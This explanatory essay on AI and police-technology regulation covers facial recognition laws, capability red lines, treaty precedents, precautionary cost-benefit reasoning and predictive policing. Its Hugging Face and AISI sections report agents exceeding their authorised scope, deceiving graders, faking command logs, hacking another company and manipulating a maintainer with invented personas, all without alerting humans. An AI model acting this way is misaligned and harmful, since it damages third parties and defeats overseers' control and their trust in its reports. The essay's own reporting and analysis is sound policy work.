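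The government supports police use of facial recognition, and so did two in three people in a Home Office survey, according to *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework*. Ministers accept that public support has limits. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, would not expect police to use live cameras to find someone with an unpaid parking fine, TechRadar reports in *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

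The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) addresses both arguments for a ban, errors and surveillance. To reduce errors, independent testers would have to check police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. To limit surveillance, a new law would allow facial recognition only where its use was proportionate and officers believed that wanted people could be present. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The government would write one code of practice for police and another for businesses. The framework would also extend to other public bodies.

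The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, supports the legislation but accepts much of the campaigners' account of the problem. He wrote in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, published on 17 November 2026, that live facial recognition is intrusive and conflicts directly with rights to privacy, peaceful assembly, and freedom of movement and expression. He thinks that clear law and strong oversight can reduce the danger while letting the police benefit. But the plans do not yet explain how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular technology is acceptable, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. Webster has also seen police forces run live deployments in different ways.

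### How campaigners reply

British campaigners object to the timing as well as the rules. The Home Office expected new legislation to take about two years, according to Computer Weekly, and the human rights group Liberty urged it to halt the expansion during the consultation. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that Big Brother Watch wanted police to stop using the technology altogether until the consultation ended. The government instead spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. At least 14 forces in England and Wales have used the technology, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. By the time Parliament votes, a ban would mean taking away equipment that many forces rely on.

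According to TechRadar, privacy groups also call live facial recognition "an indiscriminate tool". This is the best answer to the comparison with DNA, because police usually take fingerprints and DNA from people they have arrested or from crime scenes, while live cameras scan everyone who walks past. The proposed requirement that officers believe wanted people could be present does little to change this, since wanted people could be present on almost any busy high street. A stricter law could require evidence that a particular person was likely to be there.

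At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching court orders or notification requirements. The government sees this as effective monitoring of dangerous people. But even if every match was correct, the other 79 stops led to no such arrest. Many people will think that convicted sex offenders should put up with these checks, but supporters of a ban worry about who will be added to the watchlist next. The same vans could look for protesters or people who have overstayed their visas.

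Not all critics demand a permanent ban. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* asks the government to stop the rollout at least until auditors have examined how police forces protect data and privacy, and to write strict limits into any law that follows. It warns against copying the EU AI Act, whose safeguards it considers vague and easy to circumvent. A pause makes sense for someone worried mainly about errors, because testing and better procedures could reduce them to an acceptable level. Someone who thinks the technology threatens rights even when it works has to decide whether legal limits on watchlists and data would survive a government that wanted to remove them. In the United States, the sponsors of the federal bill say agencies have already used the technology against immigrants and protesters.

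## The case for red lines on dangerous capabilities

The argument for capability red lines starts from harms that might leave nobody able to use the evidence to write a better rule. Lawmakers can do that when the police wrongly arrest someone or a city regrets installing cameras. The person arrested can also sue, and the city can switch the cameras off, though neither remedy gives anyone back six months spent in jail.

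### Why the rule would come before release

Many safety rules grew out of accidents. Investigators examine a crashed aircraft, the manufacturer changes the part that failed, and flying gets safer. This works because the crash is over by the time the investigators arrive. But an engineered pandemic would still be spreading, and so would an AI system that had escaped human control and was copying itself between computers. In support of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition to governments, the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes".

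The case for an outright prohibition depends on harms that people cannot stop or reverse once they have begun. The size of a harm is not enough on its own. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Societies have recovered from many disasters of that size and learned from them.

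A red line on a dangerous capability would apply to the model itself because a general-purpose model acquires most of its knowledge and skills in training. If one company builds a homework tutor on the model and another builds a travel agent, both products use a model with the same knowledge of biology. A regulator who banned dangerous uses one at a time would have to follow thousands of products, while a limit on the model would cover them all. However, customers can add abilities later by training the model further or connecting it to other software, so Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess whole systems, including their tools and interfaces. Developers who tested for a red line only once, at the end of training, would miss these additions.

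A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes, but no authority can get back every copy of a trained AI model once its developer has published it or a thief has stolen it. The model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it, run it and train away its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so this part of the argument supports stricter rules for published models than for hosted ones.

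Hosting a model does not remove the danger. If 100 million people used it and one in ten million wanted to start an epidemic, the safeguards would have to stop ten people every time they tried, because a single successful attempt could be enough to start one.

If all this is right, the rule has to apply before release and bind the developer, who can test the model before anyone else has a copy. For some abilities, restricting release is not enough. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked another company's platform. A ban on releasing such agents would not have prevented that, but a ban on developing them might have.

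Jackson and colleagues question whether the danger lies in the capability itself. They regard capabilities as sources of risk that cause harm only when an attacker uses them against a weakly defended target. A model that finds flaws in software is much less dangerous if everyone has already repaired them. Supporters of red lines can accept this and still want the limit, because a developer can decide what to build next month, but nobody can find every would-be attacker or vaccinate the whole world that quickly. This reply is more convincing for pathogens than for software, where defenders can use the same model to find the flaws first.

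### The Beijing statement

In March 2024 computer scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. As the research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they agreed on a statement against developing AI systems that cross any of five lines:

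- **Replication or improvement:** copying or improving themselves autonomously.
- **Power seeking:** trying to gain power.
- **Weapons:** enabling people to build weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** enabling or carrying out attacks on computer systems.
- **Deception:** deceiving the people who made them.

The red lines on weapons and cyberattacks mainly address what people might do with AI, while those on replication and power seeking address how humans might lose control of it. Deception matters for all of them, because a system that could reliably fool its developers could hide that it had crossed another line.

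The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials the next day. FAR.AI, whose project hosted the meeting, says the officials were enthusiastic. That is encouraging, but it did not commit China to anything.

### The Global Call

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society gathered more than 300 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and AI executives, for the Global Call, which they launched at the UN in September 2025. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Kate Crawford, lead author of the AI Now Institute's 2019 report against emotion recognition, also signed, so the campaign has some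 support from critics better known for opposing particular uses.

The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested a more modest timetable, in which they hoped that by December 2026 either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or willing countries would issue a joint statement launching talks on a treaty. Either outcome would have started negotiations, but enforcement would still have been years away.

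The organisers give ten examples of possible red lines without endorsing any. They sort the examples into "uses" and "behaviors", and define behaviours as what AI systems can do, which merges behaviour with capability. The last column of the table classifies each example by its wording.

| Example | Organisers' heading | What it would prohibit | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Use | Giving AI authority over launches or critical command decisions | Use ban |
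| Autonomous weapons | Use | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use ban |
| Mass surveillance | Use | AI for mass surveillance or social scoring | Use ban |
| Impersonation | Use | Systems that pass as human without disclosure | Use ban and behaviour red line |
| Children's safety | Use | Generating child sexual abuse material; manipulating minors | Use ban and behaviour red line |
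| Superhuman persuasion | Use | Deploying systems more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations | Use ban tied to a capability |
| Cyberattacks | Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability red line, at release |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying systems that help to develop them | Capability red line, at deployment |
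| Self-replication | Behaviour | Developing systems able to copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation | Capability red line, at development |
| Termination | Behaviour | Developing systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | Required safety feature, at development |

Under the wording on weapons of mass destruction, a developer could train a model that was expert in pathogens and keep it in-house, where someone could still steal it. The Beijing scientists opposed developing such systems, which fits the irreversibility argument better.

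### Which dangers need red lines

The Future Society later asked a wider group what AI should never be allowed to do. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors in London in December 2025, at a conference called the Athens Roundtable. They came from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their answers into seven domains:

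- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The inclusion of human rights shows that some people who want limits on catastrophic capabilities see rights as part of the same cause. But including them had less support elsewhere. The organisers of the Global Call say that six domains came up in every workshop they held. These included autonomous weapons and children's safety, but not human rights. A treaty limited to those six domains would probably leave police cameras to national law.

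The Athens proposals also show that a red line can reach well beyond the original concern. To prevent runaway self-improvement, some participants wanted to ban systems that update themselves in real time from new data, as some ordinary software for recommending videos and detecting fraud does. Others wanted to deny advanced models access to large financial or cloud computing services, but a capable system might evade this restriction by persuading a person to act for it. The Future Society notes that these ideas had notable support in the discussion groups but were not a consensus.

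### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments have not agreed on capability red lines and will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A day earlier he had urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, so even that broader goal would not be due until late 2027.

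The year's summits did not produce international agreement on red lines. The campaign had hoped that countries would endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. The organisers later reported a workshop during the summit but no endorsement. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the resulting Bridgetown Call to Action as asking for more investment in the AI capacity of poorer countries.

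AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. That month the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. There the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against a drift "toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

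The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. The scope of that agreement is unclear, because the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major" actions (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the promise will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

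That promise restricts how armed forces use AI but not what they build. The two countries' 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, which 193 countries adopted, also limit only uses. On capabilities, governments have only promised, in Seoul, to identify conditional thresholds. A government can easily agree to keep a human in charge while it still wants one there, but a capability limit would require it to give up something that a rival might build.

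### Treaties as models

Supporters of red lines often point to weapons treaties as proof that rivals can give up dangerous technologies. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a good precedent for regulating more than use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons in war, and the convention also banned developing and stockpiling them. But the convention's ban still depends on purpose, since a laboratory may keep a deadly pathogen to develop a vaccine. A capability red line would treat two identical models the same way, whatever their purpose.

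The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that countries will let outsiders inspect their chemical weapons. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. But deleting an AI model, unlike destroying nerve agent, achieves nothing if another copy survives.

Governments acted against human cloning before anyone was known to have done it, and supporters of red lines want them to do the same with dangerous AI capabilities. The UN's 2005 declaration on cloning is not binding, but many countries have their own bans. These bans are easy to obey because cloning people offers no great military or commercial advantage, whereas an AI system that can find flaws in an enemy's software offers both.

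Nuclear test bans restrict a step that countries take to develop a weapon, much as a red line would restrict training. Test bans rely on other countries being able to detect the shaking from a large underground explosion, but training a dangerous model produces no signal as distinctive. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it.

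The Global Call's organisers also mention the Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller powers and campaigners achieved without the largest militaries. That treaty is a poor precedent for capability limits. Giving up landmines protects a country's own civilians whatever others do, but a country with no advanced AI developers cannot make the world much safer by promising not to build a dangerous model.

### Objections to the idea

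Banning a capability also prevents its beneficial uses. Knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen more infectious can also help a vaccine researcher anticipate the next outbreak. Participants in the Athens discussions noted that AI systems already help train and improve other AI systems, and a strict line on self-improvement could therefore stop ordinary research. To avoid this, the Global Call's example prohibits only systems that can improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another option is to draw the lines narrowly, around abilities that few legitimate users need, and let approved laboratories work with specialised models under tight security. That would protect much of the research, but it would turn an absolute prohibition into a licensing system.

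Others expect rivals to cheat. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned it. Bessent argues that a technological lead is America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Supporters reply that a pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system would also threaten the country that created it, so each government has a selfish reason to hold back. They add that the biological and nuclear treaties date from the Cold War, when rival governments also distrusted each other. This reply is persuasive for self-replicating systems, which no government should want outside human control, but much weaker for cyberattacks, because a government can aim those at its enemies and may want the capability.

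Red lines might also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of testing over more customers. If proving that a model is on the safe side of a line costs $5 million, that is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion on development, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. Support from senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic will do little to reduce the suspicion that red lines serve large firms. The burden on start-ups would be much lighter if the rule covered only the most capable models, since most start-ups build on models that others have trained. Governments could also pay for the tests. An absolute line would also stop the largest developers first, because they are likely to reach it first.

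The danger of concentrated power is harder to dismiss when it concerns countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them, and an AI treaty could preserve the lead of the United States and China in the same way. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the Bridgetown summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A red line is compatible with that if it also binds the two leading countries and covers the models they have already built.

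## Whether a ban should wait for documented harm

Most of the harms that use bans address have already happened. For example, police have jailed innocent people after false facial recognition matches. Capability red lines are meant to prevent harms such as a pandemic started by an AI system, which has not happened. Supporters of the two approaches therefore often disagree about whether lawmakers should prohibit something before it hurts anyone.

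In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. On this view, talk of extinction draws attention away from harm to identifiable people.

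One argument for waiting is that documented harm gives legislators evidence to work from. After a wrongful arrest, they can ask which rule would have prevented it, and the person arrested can testify. A hypothetical pandemic has no victims to question, so whoever tells the most frightening story may end up shaping the law. The claim that hypothetical risks draw attention away from documented harms is harder to assess. The EU put its use bans and its duties on systemic risk in the same Act, so lawmakers can evidently work on both, though their time is limited.

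Others argue that waiting for proof is reckless when the first case of harm could leave no chance to act afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in described below, doubts that people will again get "such a clear warning shot before it's too late" (Cotra, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

### How the European Commission used evidence

The AI Act requires the European Commission to review the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 every year. In its first review, in May 2026, the Commission set two conditions for adding a prohibition. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and other EU laws must not fully cover it. Neither condition requires a minimum number of victims, but the Commission looked for evidence of harm.

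The Commission started with 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database, which uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mostly the news media. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About a tenth involved products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission set these aside, along with incidents that the Act's transparency rules should address and hypothetical ones that had harmed nobody. It looked more closely at the remaining 1,100 or so, about 30% of the total. About two thirds of those concerned practices that Article 5 already covered or that might belong there.

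Some respondents to a public consultation wanted the ban on emotion recognition extended to sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, because it had no empirical evidence that the rules for high-risk systems would fail to protect people. But those rules did not yet apply, so nobody could have evidence of how they worked in practice. The Commission marked the idea for further consideration.

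The review identified one potential gap, concerning sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated child abuse material. The existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not apply because the software does not manipulate its victims into doing anything. EU legislators have since added a prohibition. Waiting for evidence worked well in that the incidents showed which gap to close, but the prohibition came too late to protect the people already depicted.

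### What an incident count cannot show

If software rates a job applicant as dishonest, the applicant may never learn why the employer rejected them. Better reporting could reveal some of these cases, but it would not help when someone stays away from a protest because of the cameras, since nothing happens that a journalist could report. Counting incidents therefore misses some of the harm that rights campaigners care about most.

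A successful ban removes evidence that it is needed. If employers stop using emotion recognition because it is illegal, complaints about it will fall, and a later reviewer could conclude that the ban is unnecessary.

The incident count is even less informative about catastrophes. The Commission looked for damage that had happened or had been reasonably likely to happen. If a model could help someone make a pathogen but nobody had tried, the count would stay at zero until the first attack.

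Near misses could give some warning. But the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 do not require anyone to report them, and provide no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible, according to research cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The paper itself covers the EU and 19 countries that have no leading AI developer. Prohibitions there address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI systems can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

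Some use bans are precautionary too. The EU's workplace ban on emotion recognition applies even if the software has not misjudged anyone, and the Commission defends Article 5 by appealing to rights and values rather than documented injuries. Someone who supports the ban on those grounds cannot reject a capability red line merely because the harm has not happened yet, though they could still reject it because it would cost too much or because the harm is too unlikely.

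### When a precautionary ban pays

A ban is worth having if

p × L > C

where p is the amount by which the ban lowers the probability of the harm, L is the loss if the harm happens, and C is the cost of the ban, including the benefits people give up. All the numbers in the examples that follow are invented.

Suppose 2,000 employees unfairly lose their jobs every year because of emotion-recognition software, and each loses €30,000, for a total of €60 million. If a ban would prevent all of these losses and cost employers €20 million, it is worth having. Researchers could estimate the number of dismissals from surveys and court records. Even if the true number were only 1,000, the ban would prevent €30 million in losses, which is still more than it would cost employers.

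Suppose a capability red line would cost €10 billion and might prevent a catastrophe costing €100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output.

| Assumed reduction in the probability of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | €100 billion | The ban saves ten times what it costs |
| 1 in 10,000 | €10 billion | The ban breaks even |
| 1 in 100,000 | €1 billion | The ban costs ten times what it saves |

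The decision depends entirely on which row is right, and nobody can measure that. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by breaking it into steps and assigning each a probability. This method was first applied on a large scale in a 1975 American study of reactor safety. As Jackson and colleagues explain, it relies on engineers being able to list most of the ways a plant could fail. General-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody listed. There are few methods for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe and no consensus on which are best, although the EU, in its code of practice, asks developers to use "state of the art" ones.

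Opponents of precaution can fairly object that a large enough potential loss makes any ban look worthwhile, however unlikely the loss is. The same reasoning could also justify allowing a model, because banning it might remove a small chance of stopping a catastrophe such as a natural pandemic. Multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss therefore can't settle whether to ban a model unless someone does the same calculation for allowing it and for banning it.

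Irreversible damage is a stronger reason for an early ban than reversible damage, even when the yearly amount is the same. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new product does €20 billion of damage a year, and a year of use would show whether it does. Banning it for that year would cost €10 billion. If lawmakers could stop the damage as soon as they discovered it, waiting would cost an expected €2 billion (10% of €20 billion), so they should wait. If the damage, once started, would continue for 50 years whatever they did, waiting would cost an expected €100 billion (10% of €1 trillion), so they should ban the product at once.

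Waiting for evidence is useful when legislators can still act on what they learn. They usually can after passing a precautionary ban, because they can repeal or relax it, as New Orleans and Virginia did when they relaxed their bans on facial recognition. Repeal may not undo all of a ban's effects, since companies may have moved elsewhere, but it is much easier than recalling a stolen model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

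In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Until then, someone who wanted evidence of harm before legislating could say that AI systems escaping human control had never hurt anybody outside a laboratory. The fullest account of how the agents behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence.

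OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to exploit a specific flaw in a piece of software to obtain a secret code, called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. But an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs were impossible to crack in the intended way. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products, to see what the models could do.

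OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it let them install software from an internal store. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could create folders there, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It asked for help in a folder name. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

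Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the software. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each flag, so hundreds began looking for ways to deceive the grader. One agent divided up the work, and some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. Agents also learned to fake the record of which commands they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained these fakes, though all the ones the investigators found were small tests.

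The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that people had left exposed online. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that let them read files on Hugging Face's servers, then found a way to run commands there. About 700 agents took part. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's computers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many agents stopped running early that day, probably because something outside their control ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

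They did not need to do any of this, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. An agent that submitted its calculated flag on the first evening would have passed.

Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one.

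The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to a group of its research computers.

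METR's account has limits too. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They found it unreliable and could not rule out that it had misled them. The main facts are much more certain than the details about motives, because OpenAI and Hugging Face independently confirm that the break-in happened.

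### Nineteen actions in ten test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour later that month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

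In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within an hour. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they are not independent cases. All the Mythos 5 actions came from 9 of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had disabled the developers' filters against hacking.

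AISI's agents exceeded the scope of the exercise, but AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had not explicitly told them to avoid deceiving people. Some faulty prompts also led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, but agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

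### How far the evidence reaches

METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found nearly 700 cases of agents acting against their users' direct orders between October 2025 and March 2026. Reports rose fivefold in that time (TBS Graduates, *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*), although growing use of agents could explain some of the rise.

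The incidents show that AI agents sometimes pursue a task in ways their operators had not authorised, and that large numbers of them can cooperate in doing so, but not that a catastrophe is likely. Nobody died, and the agents at OpenAI were mostly trying to fool a grading program rather than the people in charge. METR's investigators did not study whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

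Cotra says the attack "feels like" more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This impression rests on the fear that future agents could hide a lasting presence inside an AI company and bring newer models into the scheme, until they controlled the company's research. Cotra expects agents to be able to hide such a presence within about six months. The later steps are much more speculative, and they would give people several chances to notice.

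The break-in can still change the result of this calculation. Suppose a sceptic believed in June 2026 that there was a 1 in 100 chance that agents would ever attack another company without instructions, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe that a ban could prevent. Together those estimates give 1 in 100,000, the row of the table in which the ban is not worth its cost. Now that an attack has happened, the first estimate becomes 100% and the combined probability rises to 1 in 1,000, at which the ban's expected benefit is ten times its cost. But the sceptic could also lower the second estimate, because an attack by 700 agents ended without a disaster, so the dispute is now about how far AI systems would go rather than whether they would attack at all.

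Hugging Face is also the identifiable victim that a harm-first approach requires, but there was evidence before it was harmed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant this was and allowed testing to resume. Nobody outside the company could have counted those events in a public database, because the agents had not yet attacked anyone else.

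## How hard it is to define predictive policing

A ban has to make clear what it covers. That was fairly easy for live facial recognition in a shopping mall, but it is harder for predictive policing, which is software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. Police have long made both kinds of forecast, often with only a map and pins.

### Forecasts about places and people

PredPol, the best-known American product, forecast crime by place. Its model came from the study of earthquakes, where one tremor makes others nearby more likely for a while. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), gives the formula for the expected crime rate in one area at time t:

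λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's normal crime rate, and the sum runs over all earlier crimes there, at times tᵢ. Each crime sets off θ more on average, and ω is how fast this effect fades. Suppose an area normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 a day. Just after a burglary the forecast doubles to 0.04, and a week later it has fallen to 0.03. The police then patrol the areas with the highest forecasts. In Santa Cruz, California, which began using such a programme in 2011, the areas were blocks of 500 by 500 feet, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

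Other systems score people. Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, used software to score every known offender in the area, about 250,000 people, on how likely they were to commit burglary, stalking or serious domestic or sexual violence. The Bristol Cable's *Cops need to come clean on predictive policing of 250,000 people* (2020) describes a score that drew on criminal history and gave violent crimes more weight. In a simple version, each past theft might add one point and each assault three. A machine-learning system sets the weights based on which details were more common among people who went on to offend.

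Those details do not have to be about crime. The same force and Bristol City Council built a database on close to half a million people, which included records of their mental health, housing, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that officials used it to score thousands of adults and children.

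### The feedback loop

The main technical objection to predictive policing is that police can only find crime where they go. If the software sends them to one district, they find crime there, and their findings become the data for the next forecast.

Ensign and colleagues consider an officer who finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to another. They prove that a model that learns only from the crimes the officer finds will eventually send the officer to the second district every time. The table shows a simplified version in which the police make 1,000 visits a month. They split the first month's visits evenly, then divide each later month's visits in proportion to the crimes they found in each district the month before.

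| Month | Visits to district A (10%) | Visits to district B (11%) | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

If patrols should match the amount of crime, the split in month 2 is right. But the police keep moving patrols to B, and after two years their records show about 11 times as much crime there as in A. The police also wouldn't correct an old bias by following their records. If the two districts had identical crime rates but the police began with a 60:40 split, they would keep that split indefinitely.

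The researchers also ran a simulation with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. When patrols were split between the two districts with the most recorded crime, the top district should have received 56.7% of them, but the model gradually shifted to sending it 100%.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police from a district that no officer visits. If reported crimes carry half the weight in the data, the researchers' formula gives the Oakland district about 60% of patrols, much closer to the correct share. The objection is therefore strongest for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, and weaker for burglary, which victims usually report. However, the formula assumes that people in both districts are equally willing to call the police. When the researchers simulated PredPol's own model, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even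 with many reported crimes in the data.

One proposed fix for the feedback loop is to filter the data, so that if police spend 90% of their time in a district, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there. With this correction, simulated forecasts hovered around the true split of crime between districts. If developers can fix the loop this way, it is a better argument for regulating the software's design than for banning it. The fix might fail, though, where police records are skewed in other ways.

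Fixing the data does not answer people who object to the prediction itself. Siân Berry, a Green MP, told the House of Commons in June 2025 that predictive policing systems infringe the right to privacy and the presumption of innocence, whatever their accuracy (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Her argument works better against a score attached to a named person than against a map of burglaries, which doesn't identify anyone as a suspect.

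### Do the forecasts work?

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts that place-based software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 forecasts matched, a success rate of under 0.5%. The software made about 80 forecasts a day and was right about once every three days. Its success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

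The Markup used only forecasts for places that officers had not patrolled, so the police could not say that their presence had prevented the crimes. But a low hit rate does not show that the forecasts were worse than the alternatives. If a typical block had a crime of the predicted kind on one day in 1,000, software that was right one time in 200 would be five times better than chance, but still of little use to the officer sent there. Plainfield may also be unusual, since it was the only one of 38 police departments willing to provide information, as Al-Sibai notes in *Minority Report*.

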